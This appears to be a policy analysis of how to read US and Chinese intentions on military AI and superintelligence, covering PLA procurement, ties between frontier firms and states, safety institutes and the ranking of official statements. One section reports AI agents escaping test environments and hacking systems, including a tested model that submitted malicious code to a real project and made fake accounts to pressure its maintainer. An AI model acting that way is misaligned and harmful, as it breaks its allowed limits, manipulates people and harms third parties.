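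Its technical work matters more. Sheehan notes that the ministry takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities. The results can be used to repair systems or to break into them, so the testing alone does not reveal which use the ministry intends. The same is true of American testing. In October 2024 President Biden ordered the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models could help with cyberattacks. When American agencies discover a software flaw, a committee from several departments decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying.

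American intelligence agencies also use AI, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, runs part of Maven. The agencies also advise the president on China's intentions. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The existence of such a strategy was already public, because the State Council's 2017 plan set a similar goal for the same year. The assessment contains much less about which ministries are pursuing the goal, or what they would give up for it. Intelligence can also support one side of a domestic argument, as the memo on Megaspeed did when other officials were pressing Commerce to act.

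### Did the leader know?

Foreign officials have several times concluded that China's armed forces acted without their leader's knowledge. The evidence was usually thin.

On 11 January 2007, a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite. The foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm it publicly, and the American national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, publicly questioned how far up the Chinese government anyone had known of the test and approved it. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007) inferred that the foreign ministry had known nothing, and that President Hu Jintao might have been the only leader outside the military units involved who had known.

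Mulvenon, in *Rogue Warriors?*, considered whether Hu had known nothing, had known about the programme but not the date, or had known both and misjudged the world's reaction. The silence was easiest to explain if Hu had known nothing, but Mulvenon still thought it most plausible that he had known about the programme and not the date. Some invented numbers show why that is reasonable. Suppose the chances before the silence were 10% that Hu knew nothing, 50% that he knew only about the programme and 40% that he knew both. Suppose also that a silence of 12 days would follow in 80%, 50% and 25% of such cases. The chance that he knew nothing then rises to

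(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25) = 0.08/0.43,

or about 19%. The chance that he knew only about the programme rises to 58%. A confused response is therefore some evidence that the leader was surprised, but it cannot carry the claim that the army had gone rogue.

In *China's ASAT Test*, a June 2007 study from the US National Defense University, Saunders and Lutes judged that senior leaders had almost certainly approved the programme. In November, two American researchers, Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, described what Chinese people close to the project had told them. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (2007), engineers had driven the project and the test took place when the technology was ready. Officials had probably heard that the debris would raise the risk of damage to another satellite by only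 about 1%. Some in China regarded the test as a policy failure. People who built a weapon have reasons to make it sound like routine engineering, and Kulacki and Lewis themselves said that they could not determine China's intentions from the available information.

China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, made its first test flight on 11 January 2011, hours before the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, met President Hu Jintao in Beijing. When Gates raised the flight, neither Hu nor the other civilians in the room seemed to know about it, according to a senior American official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011). Hu then told Gates that the test had been planned in advance and had nothing to do with the visit, The Washington Times reported (2011).

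The evidence that the leader had not known about the flight was how a few men had looked in a meeting, and a leader who wanted to deny sending a message would have tried to look the same way. Analysts quoted in a report reproduced by CNAS (2011), a Washington think tank, thought the military must have known the flight would coincide with the visit, because it had displayed the secret jet at an airfield that outsiders could easily watch.

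Three days later Gates spoke of a worrying "disconnect" between China's military and civilian leaders. But International Business Times' *Stealth flight sparks China politics guessing game* reports that he also attributed the timing to bureaucratic mistakes and said he had no doubt that Hu was in overall control. Swaine's later interviews with Chinese officials, scholars and officers support this milder view. He concluded that China's leader approved major weapons programmes but was almost certainly not told beforehand about individual tests. Swaine did not establish what Hu knew that morning.

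In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a visit to Beijing. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. Two weeks later Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said that Xi had probably known about the balloon programme but not this flight, as Schmitt and Montague (2023) reported. Kahl took this as a sign of "a major civil-military divide", though he introduced part of his account with "I suspect". Beijing's recent behaviour was better evidence. An analyst quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Balloon recovery begins as US weighs what China's leaders knew* said that all recent signals suggested Beijing wanted the visit to go well. In June, President Biden told donors that Xi had been embarrassed because "he didn't know it was there", according to The Star's *Biden says Xi was unaware of wayward balloon,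 wants relationship* (2023). Biden wanted to repair relations at the time, and it was easier to forgive Xi if he had not known about the flight.

In September 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, said that the intelligence agencies were highly confident the balloon had collected nothing over the United States, and that wind had probably blown it off course. If the wind did, nobody in China decided to fly it over Montana, and the army had no such decision to hide from Xi. Officers may still have been slow to tell him that it had drifted. That would be a failure to report an accident, which happens in most armed forces and is much less serious than a split between the army and the Party.

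Chinese leaders have had to make the same judgement about Washington. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. In the notes to his study of Chinese crises, Swaine reports that China's leaders asked their foreign affairs staff specifically whether President Clinton had ordered the bombing. This was a good question because it separated the president from his air force and intelligence agencies. But General Xiong Guangkai, who oversaw military intelligence, persuaded the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, that the attack could not have been an accident.

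American investigators later found that the CIA had proposed the target after mistaking the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, which was a few hundred metres away. The databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy at an old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but the Chinese government did not accept the explanation. Xiong's reasoning resembled Jervis's examples from earlier diplomacy. He could not believe that such a capable military would make such a crude mistake, so he looked for a purpose behind the bombing.

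### Independence, design or poor coordination

The PLA is hard to see as independent because it belongs to the Communist Party and takes its orders from one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. *Civil-Military "Rules of the Game"* (Scobell, 2017) explains that no other civilian leader commands soldiers. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, Premier Wen Jiabao wanted the government and the army to run the relief effort from a shared headquarters. A general on the commission reportedly refused because Wen was not in his chain of command. The general was following the rules, though a foreign observer might have mistaken his refusal for defiance.

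The PLA has wide freedom to decide how to train, what to buy and how to deal with foreign forces, so it is normal for its actions to surprise the foreign ministry. That surprise is almost no evidence about what the leader knew. Hawkish officers can also be useful to the leader. Scobell thinks some of the fierce warnings soldiers issued during the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis were scripted to deter Taiwan.

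So an act that embarrasses a leader may have come from officers who defied him, from the leader himself, or from officers who had his general approval but told nobody the date. The table lists the evidence each case would tend to leave.

| What to look for | Officers defied the leader | The leader ordered it | Nobody coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | None, or an order against it | An order for that time and place | Approval of the programme, with the date left to a lower office |
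| The first official response | Silence, then an investigation | A prepared statement that the ministries repeat | Silence and contradictions |
| The officers' careers | Dismissals, public or quiet | No change, or promotions | No change, or a mild reprimand |
| The next similar act | Stops, or continues against orders | Recurs when the same message is useful | Recurs with better notice or timing |

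Mulvenon used evidence of this kind for the 2007 test. He noted that when China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, the government had a statement ready that day calling for a world conference on disarmament. In 2007 it had nothing ready, which counts against a planned attempt to force the United States into talks on space weapons. He also suggested watching whether Hu punished officers such as Chen Bingde, whose department ran the test. That September, Chen became chief of the general staff. When China tested a missile interceptor in January 2010, the state news agency announced it the same day.

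Both facts are consistent with poor coordination followed by some learning, though a leader who had ordered the 2007 test and misjudged the reaction might have acted the same way. Defiance is a poor explanation, because Hu is unlikely to have promoted a man who had deceived him about a weapon. None of the four cases includes evidence that an officer disobeyed a direct order from the leader.

Poor coordination is still dangerous. If a Chinese drone or an American cyber unit does damage under standing authority, a leader who answers a crisis hotline may not know what his forces have done. The other side will have to decide whether to believe him before an inquiry can finish.

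### Why journals are a poor guide

Outsiders often judge the PLA's intentions from what its officers publish. Kulacki (2009), in *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Technology in Chinese Open-Source Publications*, checked how well this works. He searched a Chinese database for articles that mentioned anti-satellite weapons and were published before China's 2007 anti-satellite test, and found 1,486. Nearly half only reviewed other writing, most of it foreign, while 29% offered analysis, 16% were polemics, and 6% were technical studies. A report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had relied on 20 articles and three books, a list it called exhaustive.

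The most quoted Chinese article was an essay by a junior officer, Wang Hucheng, about the American military's weak points. More than a dozen American publications cited it as evidence of how Chinese leaders approached war in space. But all of Wang's specific information about those weak points came from American sources, including Pentagon reviews, so American planners were mistaking their own concerns for Chinese plans. A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake with the paper on military AI by Courtney, a navy lieutenant.

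Quam took a more favourable view of the journals, arguing that Chinese writing on space security had given several signs that a test was likely. But he wrote after the test, and anyone who searches a large literature for warnings of a past event will probably find some. Mulvenon noticed a better clue in China's official defence white paper of December 2006, which came out a month before the test and dropped the usual statement of opposition to weapons in space.

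Internal training material is also more useful than essays, because officers learn their jobs from it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Space Strategy* (2019) examined a textbook written for China's missile force. The textbook suggested that China was modelling its military space programme on the American one, whereas most American analysts had assumed that China, as the weaker side, planned to cripple the United States by attacking its satellites.

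### Where to look instead

Military spending, training and rules of command are harder to fake than an article, and soldiers have to work within them. Each of the three supports a different kind of forecast.

- **Procurement** shows what a force is trying out. The small PLA contracts of 2023 and 2024 support a forecast of many trials. A forecast that the PLA will depend on AI to choose targets needs evidence of large repeat orders for the same system.
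- **Budgets** show what a force will pay to keep. Congress publishes much of the American defence budget, so an analyst can see whether a Pace-Setting Project still has money in its third year. China publishes a total and little detail.
- **Exercises** show what units can do. Officers who have never practised with a system are unlikely to rely on it on the first day of a war. A parade is much weaker evidence. China's in September 2025 featured unmanned vehicles and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, as The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* recounts, but driving a vehicle past a crowd takes far less than using it under fire.
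- **Command rules** show who may act without asking. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before the services develop or field them. China publishes no comparable set of rules, so foreigners have to infer its practice from exercises and training manuals.

All of these sources have gaps. An earlier CSET study of American and Chinese military AI contracts found that many purchases fitted none of its categories, and that the pandemic had distorted the buying it covered. Secret programmes may not appear at all. Even so, the two governments have reportedly agreed to keep people involved in military AI decisions, and these sources can test that promise in a way journal articles cannot. If either army then bought systems that fire without a human order, practised with them and let junior officers switch them on, that would be strong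 evidence that it did not mean to keep the promise, even if its officers wrote otherwise.

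## Frontier firms and scientists

Armies reveal little about how they will use AI, but the heads of frontier firms regularly talk about their plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that his company was starting to aim past AGI at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Foreigners often read such statements as evidence of what Beijing or Washington intends.

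On their own, statements by frontier firms and scientists are weak evidence of a government's intentions. A promise of superintelligence attracts investors and engineers, so an executive is about as likely to make it whether or not the government shares the aim (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The promise is better evidence if the company has strong ties to the government.

| Question | Good evidence | What a "yes" supports |
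|---|---|---|
| Does the state fund the work? | Money without which the company would do much less of it | The state wants the work, or at least the jobs and prestige |
| Does the state direct it? | An order, plan or contract that changed what the company built | The company's aim is partly the state's |
| Does the state have access to it? | Contracts, or copies running on state computers | The state can use the result, whatever it planned |
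| Can the state stop it? | Cases in which officials halted similar work | Officials who know about the work tolerate it |

A government may use a model it never paid for, or have the power to stop work it doesn't know about. Of the ties a government can have to AI work, only directing the work bears directly on the government's intentions.

### What ties Chinese firms to the state

Chinese local governments fund AI, mostly in amounts that matter to small companies. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for AI models from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, offers 50 million yuan (about $7 million) for some foundation models. The start-up MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computers to train its M1 model, so a district's reward could have covered that. Hangzhou's offer matters little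 to Alibaba, which has announced more than $53 billion of spending.

Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* notes that DeepSeek developed in a heavily subsidised technology district, and that its presence in Beijing has added to speculation about state support. Its location is poor evidence of such support, because every company in the district shares it. The cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese governments probably spend more on AI than American ones, while private investment in American AI companies is far larger.

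Private companies have led both the development and the deployment of models in the registry of AI services since 2023. State-owned firms have filed far fewer models, with three from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the computer maker Inspur. Most of Qian's 6,000 records are probably for individual algorithms rather than models, since MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives official totals of 748 generative AI services and 435 applications by the end of 2025. Rewards for each filing also encourage companies to file more. Because the registry covers only services for the public, it would not include a secret state project to build AGI.

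It is less clear whether Beijing directs its companies towards AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that it does. Its best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry backed in 2020, and a 2023 city plan that called for new paths to AGI. It also interprets the 2017 national plan's mention of theories of "general" AI as a reference to AGI. But according to Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper, Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of specific applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, as Transformer points out. The AI+ plan never mentions AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it.

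Jamestown also cites Wu's remark about superintelligence as a sign that the party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. This assumes that Wu speaks for the Party, which Jamestown needs to show. The Beijing institute is better evidence because state bodies helped to found it. But its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. So even where the state backs AGI, it may not be backing Alibaba's version.

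*Full Stack* (2025), a RAND study by Chan, Smith and colleagues, finds that Chinese policymakers emphasize industry and the spread of AI through the economy, although DeepSeek and Alibaba have more ambitious aims. It also predicts that state support for research, talent and cheap computing will speed up Chinese AI in general. This support could bring AGI closer even if no official is aiming for it. If the government wanted AGI above all, it would probably concentrate the country's scarce chips in one project, but Transformer found no concerted move to do so.

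People who argue that the state has access to everything Chinese firms build usually rely on military-civil fusion, a policy that Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi expanded. It aims to open defence work to civilian companies and give the army access to civilian technology. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, asserts that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

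In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutes did, but eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned or had defence ties. Among notices that gave a value, the average contract was worth only about $256,000.

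Companies had ordinary reasons to bid, because military work can pay better than civilian work and bring subsidies. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused any of this. They also warn that secret contracts are missing and that many of the private companies almost certainly have informal ties to the state. The pattern looks more like an army buying from many suppliers than one that can simply take what it wants, but contracts would not record anything the army took.

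Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the PLA and, to a lesser extent, the police have adopted DeepSeek's models, and that private companies lead in selling the PLA tools built on them. But anyone can download those models, so the PLA's use of a model hardly shows that its developer is working for the Chinese army. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta.

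Beijing's power to stop a company's work is much clearer. It made Meta undo its purchase of Manus and has since tightened restrictions on engineers' travel. Under State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026, people who violate technology export controls may be unable to leave the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Wu Cishan (2026), in *China's Exit Controls on AI and Chip Talent Extend to Families' Short Trips*, relays Bloomberg reports that leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed approval to travel. Officials have now told some executives that their spouses and children need it too, even for a short holiday. The same month, the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by the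 Ukrainian site InternetUA.

These measures show the Chinese government's control over its engineers, but also its distrust of them. If it were sure they shared its aims, it would have less reason to vet their children's holidays, although it might still fear foreign spies. Beijing could stop Alibaba from pursuing superintelligence but has not, so its leaders presumably either accept Wu's plan or do not take it very seriously.

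Moonshot's latest model shows how hard it can be to tell who wanted something. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

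A week before the release, the commerce ministry published its draft ban on exporting AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Moonshot must have chosen its training data earlier, but the ministries had consulted the main companies in advance, so it may have expected the ban. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers or avoid blame for someone else's attack. No public order establishes why it chose that data. In any case, a government determined to keep hacking tools from foreigners would probably not have accepted 81%, since Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November.

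### What ties American firms to the state

The US government funds very little of the work at the country's frontier firms. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. By comparison, Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Companies also often try to steer the government, and competition with China has been one of their favourite arguments. Transformer traces this argument back almost a decade. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm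 Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". At the time, Wang ran the data company Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. He later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper on mutual sabotage.

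Some executives surely believe in the race, but a company could run the same advertisement whether or not its executives believed it. Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia maintains that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position also suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that need the chips and Nvidia sells those chips. Support for a policy that would cost the company money would be better evidence of sincerity.

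Officials do not always share the companies' view of AI. While OpenAI was announcing its turn towards superintelligence, Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", described victory in the AI race as a world that runs on American technology. A Chinese analyst who relied on statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would have misjudged the administration's aim.

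The US government's access to American models depends partly on contracts, and in early 2026 Anthropic fought the Pentagon over one. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

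*Soldiers without uniforms*, an opinion article in Daily Sabah, compares this dispute with the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it considers part of China's military effort. The article concludes that the boundary between civilian technology and military capacity "has effectively disappeared". That may be true of the technology, since one model can draft emails and plan air strikes, but civilian and military control are still separate, since a company turned down its own defence department and took it to court. No Chinese frontier firm has publicly refused the PLA, but a Chinese company would have good reason to object in private, so this is weak evidence that none has objected.

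The government's power to stop a frontier firm remains largely untested, and for now the companies are discussing limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each company show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

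Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

The US government had set neither the limits nor the measure. Anyone who had treated OpenAI's earlier promises of superintelligence as American policy would have had to conclude that the policy had changed overnight, although no official had acted. The proposal also demands little of companies until they sign an agreement that would delay a model they want to train.

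### Mistaking a company for its government

Foreign observers have already mistaken a company's work for a government's. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* examines more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao estimated how many articles on military AI would have appeared without AlphaGo by combining comparison cases that the event did not affect. The actual number rose well above the estimate. Chinese military writers also treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American state power, even though a company had done the work, mostly in Britain.

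Xiao's evidence shows what PLA writers thought, not what Xi's government planned. The writers had some basis for their views, though, because the American government can buy what companies build and may grow closer to them, as Patell and Guest point out. A company's results are therefore decent evidence of what its government could soon do, even when they don't show what it plans.

The difference matters because fear of a rival's AI could start a war. Patell and Guest model a country deciding whether to attack before the United States gains overwhelming power through AI. If attacking would do the country harm *c*, and falling victim to that power would do it harm *V*, it holds back only when it thinks its chance of becoming a victim is *c*/*V* or less.

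Suppose war would be a tenth as bad for China as subjugation, so its leaders would attack if they put the risk of subjugation above 10%. Suppose they also see a 30% chance that Washington would use such an AI against them if it had control, and a 20% chance that it would get control of a model OpenAI had built. The risk is then 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%, and they hold back. If they assume that OpenAI is an arm of the state, the risk is the full 30% and they attack, even though their view of Washington's intentions has not changed. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that the company might misuse the AI itself.

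An American reader of *Red Lines* could make the same mistake about Alibaba. A reader who assumes that the Party controls every Chinese company will see each strong Chinese model as a hostile act by the state, even those that local officials paid for to improve their district's figures.

### An escaped test that looks like an attack

Until recently a company could alarm a foreign government only by what it announced or released. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December in an article on a planned European investigation. A victim in China would have seen the intrusion without knowing that it came from an escaped test agent.

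In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) and found no resulting harm. An investigator who traced the code to its source would have found an American company's model in a British government test, though neither the company nor the government had wanted the attack.

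The origin of an intrusion can help to separate an accident from an operation, because spies usually hide where they are working from and an escaped model may not. Suppose a victim starts out 90% sure that a state is responsible and gives a test model the remaining 10%. The trail then leads straight to an AI company's test servers. If this would happen in 60% of accidents and 2% of state operations, the chance of an accident becomes

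(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.060/0.078,

or about 77%. But once governments learn to forgive accidents, a state has a reason to launch attacks from a company's servers. If 20% of state operations left such a trail, the chance of an accident would be only 25%. These percentages are invented too, but they show why "our model escaped" will become less convincing each time a government accepts it.

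Other evidence is harder to fake. A model that escapes while trying to pass a test is likely to go after something that would help it pass, such as a file of answers, rather than a military network. A company can hand over its records of what the model did, though they may reveal trade secrets, and it can also stop work. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Eleven days without training is expensive for a company in a hurry, so the pause is a costly signal that OpenAI had not wanted the model to gain that access.

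Chinese companies would probably find it harder to persuade foreigners that an escape was an accident, because many Americans believe the Party directs these companies. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, so recognising that model in an attack would not identify the attacker.

### The scientists who built China's safety association

Some of China's best-known scientists warn against the superintelligence that executives promise. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Foreigners who want cooperation often cite him as evidence that China takes the danger seriously, but his views are not necessarily the government's.

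*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Yao and others gained a platform. Chinese experts had worried about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s. In 2021 a committee advising the science ministry, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. In 2023 several Chinese scientists signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

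In November 2023 Britain invited China to an AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes. This gave the Chinese experts a model to copy and a reason to act quickly, because a country without an institute might be left out when the institutes met. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. In July the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role of China's institute, and some put up websites claiming to fill it.

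The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies rather than a single winner, and includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, introduced it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and wrote that it had government support, but she did not say which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the NDRC.

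Much about the association suggests that it exists to deal with foreigners. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it had no visible staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Singer and colleagues concluded that Beijing probably backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

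The people behind the safety institute are harder to dismiss as a front. Several of them voiced worries about AI safety years before the government had any use for such an institute. They can also reach the leadership without it. Xue advises the State Council, and Xi has written Yao a public letter of praise.

In April 2025, two months after the association's launch in Paris, the Politburo session on AI called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the association may be influencing leaders. The call is consistent with such influence, but Chinese officials make emergency plans for most things, and DeepSeek's success had just given them powerful domestic models to worry about. The association cannot have influenced the July 2024 decision because it did not exist yet, though its future members may have helped bring the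 decision about.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed voluntary domestic safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. These resemble the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, so ideas from the foreign discussions reached Chinese industry.

Singer and colleagues proposed the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025 as an early test of whether top leaders would engage with the subject. Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan there that called for safe, controllable AI and global solidarity, according to The Wire China. Beijing could have done this because it had listened to the scientists or because it wanted to look responsible abroad. A rule that made Alibaba delay a model until it passed tests for catastrophic risk would be far better evidence that it had listened, because Beijing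 would be giving up some of the growth it wants.

Both explanations could be true. Officials may have sent these scientists abroad because foreigners trust them, and the invitations that followed may have increased their influence at home. The evidence supports the claim that officials in Beijing listen to a faction worried about catastrophe, and that this faction has helped shape official language. It does not yet support a forecast that the leadership would accept slower growth on the faction's advice.

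Chinese visitors to Washington face the same difficulty. In 2024 they could have met officials at the American safety institute who took catastrophic risk seriously. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order behind much of that work, and in February his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The institute's director had resigned, and in June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. The American scientists still took catastrophic risk seriously, but they had lost much of their influence over policy.

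Politicians can make a scientist's position worse by treating him as his government's agent. When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI regulation with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026, critics accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", as Transformer reports. American companies' promotion of an AI race has a similar effect in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. The plan's first line declared a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

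## Weighing official statements that conflict

In the autumn of 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, and President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced an agreement on military AI that did not appear in China's account of the same meeting. Anyone judging either country's intentions has to decide how much weight to give each statement. An authoritative statement commits the leadership, but most of what officials, newspapers and scholars publish commits only them or their own office.

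### Six questions about one statement

On 24 September 2026 a journalist asked China's defence ministry about reports that American forces were using AI widely in their operations. The spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, replied that people must direct military uses of AI and that weapons must always stay under human control, as Sina Finance's *Military Uses of AI Should Be Led by Humans* (2026) reported. Six questions help to judge how much weight to give that answer.

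1. **Who issued it?** The defence ministry did. It mainly handles the army's dealings with foreigners and commands no troops.
2. **At what rank?** Jiang was a spokesman answering a question. A written statement in the ministry's name would have ranked higher.
3. **To which audience?** He was talking to reporters, on the day Xi was to meet Trump in Washington. Because the question was about American conduct, his answer also worked as a criticism of the United States.
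4. **In which language?** He spoke Chinese, the language Chinese officials work in. Translators have to make choices that can mislead. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so an English version may suggest a worry about faulty machines where the speaker meant enemies, or the reverse.
5. **Does it repeat a set phrase?** It mostly does. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and a Chinese position paper of 2021 had applied the idea to weapons. New wording would be more informative, because somebody senior usually has to approve it.
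6. **Does that body control the matter?** No. The Central Military Commission decides what the army buys and who may fire it.

Jiang's answer is therefore good evidence of China's official line on military AI but very weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army will build.

The same questions apply to American statements, including the one about language. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. A Chinese analyst who took the phrase in its usual technical sense would think American officials were discussing something much more specific than they were.

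### Ranking statements in Beijing and Washington

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (US National Defense University, 2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller study how China warned its opponents in crises from the Korean War onwards. They rank Chinese statements by how far each commits the leadership. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesman's answer at a press conference. In *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, an editorial outranks an article signed "Commentator", which outranks an article under an individual's name. Statements by scholars and retired officers do not commit the leadership.

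Godwin and Miller found that Chinese warnings tended to move up these levels as a dispute grew worse. A shift from a spokesman's answer to a formal government statement is therefore more informative than harsher adjectives from the same spokesman. The ranking measures commitment rather than honesty, since a government can bluff in a formal statement.

The rank of the official making a statement also matters more than who delivers it. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. He gave the warning to the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. American officials distrusted Panikkar and discounted the warning. Chinese troops entered Korea later that month.

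Godwin and Miller wrote about threats of force. The table adapts their ranking to AI policy and adds a rough American equivalent.

| What the statement commits | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The state, in a binding or formal text | A law; a decision of the Party's Central Committee; a State Council regulation | A law; a ratified treaty; a signed executive order; a rule in the Federal Register |
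| The leader, in prepared words | A published speech by Xi; the official summary of his meeting | A joint statement; a prepared presidential speech; a White House fact sheet |
| One department, in prepared words | A ministry's written statement | A department's written statement; a secretary's testimony to Congress |
| One official, speaking aloud | A spokesman's answer | A secretary's television interview; a spokesman's answer |
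| The leader, speaking off the cuff | Rarely public | Trump's remarks to reporters and many of his social media posts |
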